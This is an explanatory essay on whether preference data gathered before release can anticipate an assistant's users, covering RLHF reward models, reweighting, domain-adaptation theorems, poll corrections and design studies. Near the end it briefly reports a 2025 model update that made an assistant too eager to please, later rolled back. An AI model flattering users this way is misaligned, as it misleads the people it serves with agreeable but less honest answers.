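# Can training data gathered without the target users anticipate their values and situations?

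## Training a system before its users arrive

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. People use these assistants to draft letters, write code, look up symptoms or talk through a bad week. Companies train them partly on human judgement. Raters, who are mostly paid contractors, write example answers or pick the best of several, and training makes the program more likely to produce answers like these. The target users are the people who will use the system after its release. They are a different and far larger group than the raters, and during training nobody knows exactly who they will be or what they will ask. The requests, answers and judgements that a company collects before release are its pre-deployment data. A company that trains on this data assumes that it will resemble what users later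 ask and prefer.

Suppose a company trains an assistant on the choices of raters from one country, then releases it everywhere. A user types "I'm struggling with a loss." Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use this message in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to show how this approach can fail. Some users want an answer that affirms their faith, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength." Others want a secular one, such as "Remember that healing takes time." If most of the raters prefer the secular answer, it becomes the default for everyone. The company may never notice, since it probably tests the assistant on raters from the same pool.

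Current assistants do lean this way. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters like grief, forgiveness and marriage. About 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader. That figure may not hold for everyday questions in general, because the researchers chose the 150 questions from a set of 343 for having the largest gap between what models wrote and what a survey of 1,125 Americans expected. They also do not know the cause, which could lie in the raters, the training text or company policy.

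### From raw text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue questions rather than answer them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

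The classic recipe for turning such a model into an assistant comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT. It is old by the standards of the field, but its makers described their data unusually fully, and few have done so since. The recipe has three steps after pretraining:

1. **Example answers.** Contractors write good answers to requests, and the model trains on them until it answers in that manner. InstructGPT used about 13,000 requests here.
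2. **Comparisons.** The model produces several answers to the same request (the candidate answers), and a contractor ranks them. These rankings are preference data. A second model, the reward model, trains on them to give any answer a score, higher for answers that the raters would prefer. This step used about 33,000 requests.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant writes answers to some 31,000 further requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

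Optimising an assistant against a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model carries the raters' preferences into the finished system, so it is worth seeing how it fits them. Write $x$ for the request, $y_w$ for the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ for the one the rater turned down, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. For each comparison, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, small:

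$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer $y_w$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that estimate. It is near zero when the model gave the rater's actual choice a probability near 1, and large when that probability was near 0. As Lambert points out, only the difference in scores matters, so adding the same number to every score does not change the loss.

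If the secular answer to the bereavement message scores 2 and the religious answer scores 1, the estimated probability that a rater prefers the secular answer is $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$. If the rater prefers the secular answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater prefers the religious answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training narrows the gap between the scores. If ten raters compare the same two answers and eight choose the secular one, the average loss is smallest when the estimated probability is 0.8, which requires a score difference of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

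The score depends only on the request and the answer, not on who the rater was. So the secular answer scores 1.39 higher for everyone who sends that message, unless the message gives some clue to the sender's faith. If the target users split evenly, the right difference would have been zero, and the mistake would not be detectable from the data. Reinforcement learning then favours the higher-scoring answer. The penalty in step 3 may preserve some variety, but it does not direct the religious answers to the people who want them.

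Training practice has changed since 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Language models now write most of the example answers and supply many of the comparisons, though leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive asset and do not publish the mix of human and model comparisons. A model that judges answers still relies on somebody's instructions or earlier choices, so using one to make the comparisons also assumes that those people's judgments will suit the eventual users.

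### Four choices made in advance

Before any target user is present, the builder has to settle four things.

The first is whose requests to train on. For InstructGPT, these came mainly from customers trying out models in the Playground, an OpenAI web page. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that it had seeded with its own employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Nearly half the requests asked the model to generate text, while chat made up 8.4%, so messages like the bereaved user's were presumably rare. Customers who build a product may also want different things from the people who use it. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants to keep users on a platform for as long as possible.

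The builder must also decide who judges the system's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly for agreement with the researchers. Even so, any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers sent most comparisons to a single contractor, which hides this disagreement. The researchers also shaped the data themselves by writing the instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found at least 13 in which the researchers had likewise written starting examples, set topics or principles, or carried out evaluations.

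A rater can choose only among the answers on the screen. If the model that generates them rarely gives a bereaved person a religious reply, a devout rater will usually have to pick the least bad secular one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey. Hiring a more representative set of raters may therefore not solve the problem.

The last choice, and the easiest to make without noticing, is about the circumstances of use. A contractor at work reads the message about loss as one item in a queue, and the reply doesn't affect them. In real use, the message might come from a widow at three in the morning, or from a hospice volunteer who wants help wording a card. InstructGPT's contractors could not see where an answer would appear, so they had to infer what the writer intended and skip requests that were too unclear. For a time Ouyang and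 colleagues also asked them to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how the text would be used. An abusive paragraph, for example, does damage in a customer-service chat but is useful to someone training a filter against abuse.

### Values and contexts

These four choices can go wrong in two ways that are easy to run together. The data may misrepresent people's *values*, meaning what they want or think right. Or it may misrepresent their *contexts*: who is asking, where, for what purpose and with what at stake. (Reinforcement learning has its own technical use of "value", an estimate of future reward, which has nothing to do with ethics.)

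People who share the same values can still need different answers because their situations differ. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) consider a question with very little moral content, "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but be a bad answer for someone with high blood pressure, even if they all want to stay healthy. Differences in values can matter too, as when two mourners in identical circumstances want different replies because only one believes in God.

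Malaviya and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of missing context. They took 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test models. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of these, more than half, needed further information to be answered well. The researchers then generated plausible details about the asker and showed them to some of the judges comparing two models' answers. Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among language-model judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, and in some cases the added details reversed which model was rated higher. Some apparent differences in taste therefore come from judges picturing different askers. But the gain among people was modest, and plenty of disagreement remained.

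Missing facts and differences in values need different remedies. The assistant can often learn a missing fact during use, by asking for it or waiting for the user to mention it. A difference in values remains even when the assistant has all the facts, and someone still has to decide what the assistant should do about it. The mourner's faith is both something the mourner values and a fact the assistant lacks.

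### How much carries over

Data gathered without the target users can anticipate some features of later use better than others, so the useful question is which features a builder can predict from which data, and with how much error. Almost any group of raters would reveal that a grieving person does not want to be mocked. A decent survey could estimate, before release, what share of a country's people would welcome a religious reply. But a builder may not be able to know what a particular person wants at a given moment until that person writes to the system.

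Ouyang and colleagues offer one early measurement of such an error. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the new raters 69.6% of the time, a drop of 2.8 points. In a separate test, new contractors who had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor about as often as the original contractors did. But the new contractors came from the same hiring firms, and they too were judging other people's requests. Both results concern how closely contractors resemble one another. In late 2026, Lambert still lists as an open question whether judgements made in a professional setting transfer to the eventual users.

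One view is that most of what people want from an assistant is shared. They want it to understand the request, get the facts right, follow instructions and treat them decently, and these wishes vary little between countries. InstructGPT offers some evidence for this, since it could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. So does OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide who largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The survey also found disagreements, some of which led to changes. But the Model Spec is a document of general principles, and two people can both endorse a principle like "be considerate to the bereaved" and still want opposite replies.

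On the other view, values belong to particular communities and situations, so judgements lose much of their meaning when a builder applies them elsewhere. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that what counts as appropriate varies with the immediate situation, the identities and roles of the people in it, and the surrounding culture. For example, a joke about one's own family can be fine where the same joke about a friend's family would give offence. Many training methods ignore this variation, and Kirk and colleagues found that work on human feedback often assumed that preferences were stable, universal and objective.

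The survey evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within each country, which is evidence against expecting raters from the same place to agree. Yet the largest cluster of people in each country chose balanced answers or a mixture. Because the researchers selected answers that differed along known lines of value, the study can show that people diverge when offered such choices, but not how often these differences matter in ordinary requests. They probably matter little for a request to fix a spreadsheet.

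The case for anticipating users looks much weaker for a mourner, even when the builder has considered religion. *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests assistants as spiritual company for Muslims, includes a woman who found her mother dead eleven days earlier. Her aunts want a large gathering on the fortieth day, and she asks for help to do it "the full way". One assistant, Ansari, consoles her but declines to help organise a gathering for wailing, explaining that Islam prohibits ritual wailing. Another, Gemma, helps her plan it as an emotional release. The benchmark rewards Ansari's answer and penalises Gemma's, but the aunts, who presumably share her faith, might well prefer Gemma's.

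## When data from one group can stand for another

The people who answer a poll rarely match the people who vote, so pollsters give some answers more weight than others until the sample has the same make-up as the electorate. A builder can weight raters' answers in the same way. Whether this works depends on three conditions, and a small example with invented numbers shows the effect of each.

A company asks 1,000 raters to choose between the two earlier replies to the bereaved user, the secular one (answer 1) and the religious one (answer 2). Group A is people who seldom attend religious services, and group B is people who attend regularly.

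| Group | Share of raters | Share of target users | Prefer answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 30% |

Among the raters, the share who prefer answer 1 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. Among the target users, it is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%. Most raters prefer answer 1 and most users do not, even though raters and users in the same group have the same preferences, because the mix of groups is different. This kind of difference between training and use, in who the people are or what they ask, is called a population shift.

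### Reweighting and what it costs

To correct for a population shift, the builder weights each rater by their group's share of the target users divided by its share of the raters. A rater in group A gets a weight of 30/80 = 0.375, and a rater in group B gets 70/20 = 3.5. The 560 people in A who chose answer 1 now count as 210, and so do the 60 people in B who chose it. Together they are 420 out of a weighted total of 1,000, or 42%, which is the right figure.

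The builder can use the same weights in training by multiplying the loss on each comparison by the weight of the rater who made it. The reward model would then score answer 2 higher by log(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32, whereas without weights it would score answer 1 higher by log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. Reweighting can only make the assistant's default match the majority of the target population. Everyone would still get the same default, so 42% of users would get the reply they like less.

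It also makes the data go less far. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, give the usual formula for how many equally weighted people a weighted sample is worth:

$$n_w = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $CV$ is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean weight. In the example the mean weight is 1, so $CV^2$ equals the variance, which is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² − 1 ≈ 1.56. The 1,000 raters therefore give about as much precision as 1,000/2.56, or about 390, equally weighted raters. The margin of error grows from roughly 3 percentage points to 5.

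This is because 200 people in group B now account for 70% of the result. If, by chance, the share of them who chose answer 1 is 10 points too high, the corrected figure will be 7 points too high. The same error would have raised the uncorrected figure by only 2 points.

### Three conditions

Reweighting gave the right answer because the example met these conditions:

- Overlap: every kind of target user appears at least sometimes among the raters.
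- Recorded traits: the builder knows which raters have the traits that matter, and how common those traits are among the target users. A trait matters if it affects what people prefer and is more common in one population than in the other.
- Stable preferences: people with the same recorded traits prefer the same answers in the same proportions, whether they are raters or users.

Suppose overlap fails completely because the company has no raters from group B. Group A still contributes 0.3 × 70% = 21 percentage points to the share for answer 1. Group B could contribute between 0 and 70 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 91%. Hiring more raters from group A would not narrow that range. The company could assume that B resembles A, which gives 70%, but this would be a guess. Having a single rater from B among 1,000 would help little, since that person would get a weight of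 700.

If nobody asked the raters about religion, the builder cannot compute the weights needed to correct the 62% figure. Recording the wrong trait may be worse, because weighting by it looks like a correction. If the builder knows only the raters' ages, and the proportions of A and B are the same at every age, weighting by age would give the sample the right spread of ages but leave the wrong figure of 62% unchanged.

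Suppose overlap holds and the builder has recorded religion, but preferences aren't stable. In group B, 60% of the target users prefer answer 1, but only 30% of the raters did. The true share is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 60% = 63%. Reweighting still gives 42%, because the raters' data hasn't changed. The raw figure of 62% is close to the true share by chance, so reweighting makes the estimate worse. A difference between training and use in what people of the same recorded kind prefer is called a preference shift.

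Many apparent shifts in preference are shifts in how common some unrecorded trait is in the population. Perhaps group B contains people who attend services out of conviction, 20% of whom prefer the secular reply (answer 1), and people who attend for the company, 70% of whom prefer it. If 80% of the B raters attend out of conviction, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30% of them prefer answer 1. If only 20% of the B users attend out of conviction, 60% of them prefer it. A builder who had asked people why they attend could have reweighted within group B and arrived at 63%. So whether preferences are stable depends partly on how much the builder records.

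However, each extra trait the builder asks about divides the raters into smaller groups, some of which may be empty, so the builder gains stability but loses overlap. Some shifts also come from people's circumstances rather than their traits. The same person may judge differently at work and in mourning, which is one form of hidden context.

### A general bound

Computer scientists study this question under the name of domain adaptation: learning from examples in one setting, the source, to make predictions in another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go when each prediction is a choice between two options. Leaving out a term that allows for limited samples, the limit is

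$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is a prediction rule, such as "people in A prefer answer 1 and people in B prefer answer 2", from a set of rules that the training method can learn. The left side is the target error, the share of target users about whom the rule is wrong. The three terms on the right are as follows.

The source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the share of raters the rule is wrong about. The builder can measure it on raters held back from training. In the example it is 30%, since the rule is wrong about 30% of each group.

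Any two rules give different answers for some share of the raters and some share of the users. The distance between the populations, $d(S,T)$, is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of rules. In the example, two rules that differ only on group B give different answers for 20% of the raters and 70% of the users, a gap of 0.5. Calculating the distance requires a sample of who the target users are or what they ask, but none of their judgements. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The better the classifier tells them apart, the further apart the populations are.

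The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single rule can achieve, where the total is its error on the raters plus its error on the users. If raters and users want incompatible things, every rule does badly on at least one group, and $\lambda$ is large. In the original example, the best rule errs on 30% of each population, so $\lambda$ is 0.6.

The three terms add up to 1.4, which is useless as a forecast because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound is more helpful as a list of what can go wrong. In the earlier case where 60% of the B users prefer answer 1, the two terms that a builder could have measured in advance do not change: the source error is still 0.3 and half the distance is still 0.5. But $\lambda$ rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the rule that was wrong about 30% of users is now wrong about 51%.

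Estimating $\lambda$ requires judgements from the target users, because $\lambda$ includes the error on those users. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target judgements to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need data from another group. In their experiments, on whether Amazon reviews were favourable, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible. That was reasonable, since a word like "brilliant" is praise in a review of a novel or of a saucepan, so one rule can classify both kinds of review. It is much less clear that one rule could fit the judgements of both secular raters and devout mourners.

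A modest number of target judgements can make a large difference. The researchers also worked out how best to mix plentiful source data with scarce target data. With values chosen to resemble the review task, the bound favoured ignoring the source data, however much there was, once about 3,130 labelled target examples were available. The threshold would differ for another task, but if source data is off by a fixed amount, collecting more of it does not correct the error.

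### Could a cleverer method do better?

The bound applies to simple methods that learn from the source data as it stands. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method, including reweighting, can in general avoid the last two terms without judgements from the target.

They examined three assumptions. The first is that the populations are close together, as measured by the distance above. The second is that a single rule does well on both. The third, known as covariate shift, is that identical cases always get the same label in both populations, which corresponds to a population shift with stable preferences. The first two together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. In that case, for any learning method and any amount of data, there is some target on which the method has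 at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Reweighting worked perfectly in the A/B example because preferences were stable and there were only two groups, with many raters from each. In the impossibility proofs, the source and target cases never overlap, so the assumption that identical cases get identical labels is true but can't be used to infer target labels from source labels. Requests to an assistant are closer to the cases in the proofs, because hardly any two people write the same message in the same circumstances.

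The paper also has a pair of examples in which reweighting first succeeds and then fails. The cases lie along a line from 0 to 1. The source cases are labelled "yes" except in a narrow band of "no" near the right-hand end, which leaves a sliver of "yes" beyond it. All the target cases lie in that sliver. A method that must place a single cut-off does best on the source data by labelling everything from the start of the band onwards "no", so it gets every target case wrong. Reweighting towards the sliver corrects all of these errors. In the second example, the target labels are "no" instead of "yes", so the method gets every target case right without reweighting and every one wrong with it. The source data and the positions of the target cases are the same in both examples, so the builder can't tell which situation applies. The two versions of the A/B example, with true shares of 42% and 63%,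 form a similar pair.

These theorems describe worst cases, and the same paper acknowledges that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They mean that a builder who relies on it needs some reason, from outside the data, to think that raters and users judge alike. Even a very good reason may not be enough when samples are limited. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the range of possible cases grows. They also found settings where most of that data could be unlabelled examples from the target, which are usually cheap to collect. For an assistant, these would be samples of what users ask, without anyone's opinion of the answers.

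### Two polls

Surveys show how this plays out with real people, because an election or an official count sometimes reveals the true answer.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled people through the Xbox games console in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election (*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*). They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of the sample was under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

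The researchers corrected the sample by post-stratification. This means dividing the population into cells, estimating opinion within each cell, and averaging the estimates according to each cell's size in the population:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the estimate for cell $j$ and $N_j$ is the number of people in that cell in the population. Reweighting the A/B raters amounts to the same thing with two cells. The Xbox researchers used every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in 2008, which makes 176,256 cells. Many of these had few respondents or none. So they fitted a statistical model that estimated each trait's effect from the whole sample and let sparse cells borrow from similar ones. For the cell sizes they used exit polls from 2008, which a forecaster could have had in advance. On the day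 before the election their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result.

By contrast, the Facebook vaccine survey represented US adults poorly, despite receiving about 250,000 responses a week. Carnegie Mellon University ran it with Facebook during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bradley and colleagues found that by May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points compared with official counts, while an Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses was off by 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found a similar problem in India, where the Facebook survey was less accurate than a designed survey about a tenth of its size.

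Size gives little protection because the error depends on how much of the population is missing. Bradley and colleagues use this formula:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the population, $n$ the sample, $\sigma$ the spread of the true answers, and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. For 250,000 respondents out of 255 million adults, half of them vaccinated, the square root is about 32 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. The usual margin of error, which is tiny with so many respondents, does not include this error.

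Correcting a skewed sample worked for the Xbox poll but not for the Facebook survey, largely because of what each survey recorded and used. The Xbox poll recorded party and past vote, which are closely tied to the next vote. Two Democrats who voted for Obama in 2008 will probably vote alike, whether or not they own a console. The Facebook survey's weights relied mainly on age, gender and state. They left out education and race, so people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The survey also didn't record party, which was related to vaccination too.

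But recording more traits would probably not have been enough. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey weighted by education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also tried weighting the Axios-Ipsos poll by age and gender alone, which made its estimate only 1 point worse. The estimate was then 2 points too high, when Facebook's was 11 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos pollsters had recruited people by post and given tablets to those without internet access. Bradley and colleagues conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

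The survey's operators, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), defend it in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the vaccination figures were too high but say that the purpose was to spot trends and compare places. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination had a correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking. They estimate that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well that summer. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey got the trend wrong too, because it overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides have a point, and whether preference data is good enough likewise depends on what it is for. A biased set of raters may correctly show that one model is far better than another and still pick the wrong winner when two answers are close.

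Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the mix of people who respond can shift. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party and found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans becoming more or less willing to respond, and little from people changing their minds. Without a record of party, the shift in who responded would have looked like a change in preferences.

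### Reweighting preference data

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI training data. The work closest to the A/B example is a simulation by Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They used 3,000 tweets and a simulated population in which half the people are quick to see a tweet as offensive and half are slow to. A balanced training set had six judgements per tweet from each half. A skewed set had six from the slow half but only three from the quick half, and the researchers repaired it by copying the quick half's judgements.

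A classifier trained on the skewed set gave probabilities that were too far from the share of people who would find a tweet offensive. Adding the copied judgements corrected this almost fully. The models scored almost the same on yes-or-no labels, so a builder who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which had few positive judgements to begin with, copying helped only on ambiguous tweets. In the simulation, the added judgements were guaranteed to represent the missing people, which a real builder cannot assume.

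Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used real raters' choices from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which people from several countries scored models' answers and described themselves. They aimed to represent US adults on seven traits, including religion, education and age. In one version, they trained models only on the choices of 145 raters drawn to match US quotas. In another, they kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being drawn. They then compared the models against 75 principles from a representative panel of Americans. The models trained on the 145 raters did best, followed by the weighted models and then those trained on all the raters equally.

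This is encouraging, although the researchers drew only one panel for their main experiments, so luck may account for some of its lead. The method also relies heavily on preferences being stable across countries. The panel matched US adults on demographic traits but included people from other countries, so a Catholic graduate in her forties could stand in for an American one wherever she lived. Matching each trait separately also doesn't ensure that the combinations match. A panel can have the right number of Catholics and of graduates but too few Catholic graduates.

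Weighting groups can also make predictions less accurate when the estimates for individual groups are poor. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models generate the opinions of demographic groups and combined them to predict survey answers. Counting every group equally worked better overall than weighting groups by their share of the population, partly because the errors were larger in the groups with the largest weights. A builder who lacks raters from a large group and uses a model's guesses instead could have the same problem.

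The largest of these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), used weights to compare finished models. It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two models at once and chose between them. The researchers estimated an overall skill for each of 28 models, plus adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and averaged the adjustments using census weights. Age mattered most. A model's rank among one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over, so a ranking from mostly young raters would place it too high for the population as a whole.

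Census weights make the sample resemble a country's residents, but an assistant's users may be younger, richer or more often at work. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods for serving people with differing values, argues that researchers must name the population they mean to represent and separately justify using the same weights for every question. For example, the mix of people who ask an assistant for help with a funeral probably differs from the mix who ask it to fix their code.

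## Predicting who will use the system and for what

Weighting the raters by religion worked in the A/B example because the builder knew that 70% of the target users attended services regularly. The Xbox pollsters could take such figures from the exit polls of the previous election. No such record exists for a system that nobody has used yet, so the builder must forecast who will use it, for what and in what circumstances. The builder then uses the forecast to decide which requests to collect, which raters to hire and what to tell them about the person asking.

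### Making a forecast

Suppose a company is building an assistant for funeral homes to put on their websites. The builder starts by listing likely uses, along with the people, the setting and the misuse to expect in each case. An early version of the list might look like this:

| Purpose | User and setting | Foreseeable misuse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a death notice | Relative at home, on a laptop | A notice for someone who is alive | Funeral homes already do this by phone |
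| Compare prices | Relative, in a hurry | A competitor collecting prices | Staff say callers often ask |
| Find out what to do first after a death | Relative, on a phone | Relying on the answer as legal advice | Builder's guess |

The builder also estimates how common each use will be and how much harm a bad answer could do, since a rare use may need a lot of data if mistakes are serious. The last column helps keep guesses from being mistaken for knowledge.

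Next the builder interviews prospective users, here bereaved families and the staff who deal with them. They might explain that people usually write the notice on a phone, with three siblings arguing over the wording. Interviews are good at correcting the builder's picture of tasks people already do, but much worse at revealing what people will do with something they have never used.

The company could learn some of that from a pilot by releasing the assistant to a few funeral homes and, with consent, reading what people write. Some might come back weeks later, at night, to ask whether it is normal to feel relieved. But a pilot shows only how its participants use the assistant while it runs.

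Finally, the builder records the gaps in the forecast: groups that nobody interviewed, uses the company decided not to support, and estimates made without evidence. If all the interviews were in English, the builder should record that too. Anyone who later has to judge the dataset can then see where overlap is likely to fail, even though the gaps remain.

A forecast can omit a use or get its share of requests wrong. If the builder has labelled each request by purpose, reweighting can correct a wrong share, but it can't make up for a missing use.

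### The user in the builder's head

A builder's first list of users and uses comes largely from imagination. Akrich (1992), in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, argues that designers always build assumptions into a device about what people know, what they want and how they will behave. Akrich calls the result a script because, like a film script, it defines roles and a setting. Real users may behave differently from the people the designer imagined.

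Akrich's main example is a solar lighting kit that a government agency promoted for poorer countries, partly to create a market for the French solar-cell industry. It had a panel, a battery and a lamp. To prevent tampering, the designers chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries and left out a separate switch. They also kept the wires short because longer ones would have reduced the kit's performance. Akrich found that people in Africa had trouble fitting the kit to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not sell the right tubes or batteries, and the only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The designers had a sensible reason for each decision, but their clients were the agency that gave the kits away and the governments that received them, not the people who would use the lamps.

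Akrich admits that she saw nothing important in the plugs before she left Paris. They became important only when someone tried to use the kit in a real house, and a longer list of requirements probably would not have caught the problem.

Training data has a script in the same sense. InstructGPT's contractors skipped requests that were too unclear, so their data suits users who write clearly. OpenAI also took the requests mainly from customers trying out the models, much as the lighting designers worked for their clients.

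Builders often picture the user as themselves, especially when they have nobody else in particular in mind. In *Introduction of my research on 'gender in a digital city'*, Rommes calls it the "I-methodology" when designers follow their own preferences. Rommes studied the Digital City, an online service that opened in Amsterdam in 1994 to bring the internet to everybody. In its first year, only 9% of its users were women. In *Configuring the User as Everybody*, Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004) looked at two online platforms from that period and argued that designing for "everybody" is a poor way to allow for people's differences.

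People assumed that their users would be like themselves long before computing. Carlson (1992), in *Artifacts and Frames of Meaning*, describes how Thomas Edison's film company lost its audience in the 1910s. Its managers, who were middle-class men, assumed that viewers would be like them and made films to their own taste. The growing mass audience wanted glamour, romance and famous actors. Carlson doubts that the managers meant to impose their values. They wanted to make money and did not understand the new audience, and Carlson considers their assumption reasonable.

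### Asking people in advance

Builders who don't trust their own guesses about users can ask the users, but this can be difficult. *Configuring the user* (Woolgar, 1991) reports on eighteen months inside a company that made computers, mainly for schools. When the company wanted to test a new machine on beginners, someone suggested students from the local polytechnic. The company feared that the students would leak its plans, even though colleges were one of its main markets. It instead tested the machine on two night-shift workers from its own factory, three other people on its staff or working there temporarily, and its head of user products. Woolgar, who was working there as a project manager's assistant, was one of the six.

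These stand-ins had trouble behaving like customers, and the testers kept reminding them what a real user would know or do. One of them, Ruth, could not connect a printer because the testers had given her a cable for an older model, but she concluded that she was being stupid. A company with an unreleased AI model has the same reason to test it on its own staff, and should expect similar problems.

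Some employees also thought there was little point in asking users, who "can only know about what's available at the moment". Woolgar notes that this conveniently left the company to decide what its users would need. But the employees had a point, because someone who has never talked to a chatbot can tell an interviewer about their job or family but can only guess whether they would ask a machine for comfort.

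Woolgar uses "configuring" the user to mean that a company defines, enables and constrains what people do with its product through its design, manuals and warnings. A forecast can therefore help to make itself true. If a builder expects people to use an assistant for emails, and so makes it good at emails but clumsy with grief, people will learn to bring it emails. The usage figures will then seem to confirm the forecast. *Reconfiguring the user*, a reply to Woolgar based on a method of software development that involves users throughout, argues that users also shape designers, as do the designers' own organisations.

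Values are harder to ask about than tasks. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) argues that people work out what a value means in practice as a situation unfolds, so fixing its meaning beforehand may be impossible. For example, a fair lending system should avoid approving loans that push people into debt, while a fair diagnostic system should above all avoid missing illness. A rater told only that the system should be "fair" can't know which mistake is worse. But Arzberger and colleagues also accept that situations have a lot in common and that groups often share values. A forecast may therefore still be possible, which is a good reason to tell raters the purpose and the setting as well as the request.

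### Uses that companies did not expect

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a dilemma that affects any forecast of this kind. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse.

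In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of a model after an update made it too eager to please. Correcting the data behind a model takes longer. OpenAI at first saw GPT-3, the 2020 model on which it based InstructGPT, as a model for internal research, so it filtered toxic text out of the training data less strictly than it might have. It filtered more for later models.

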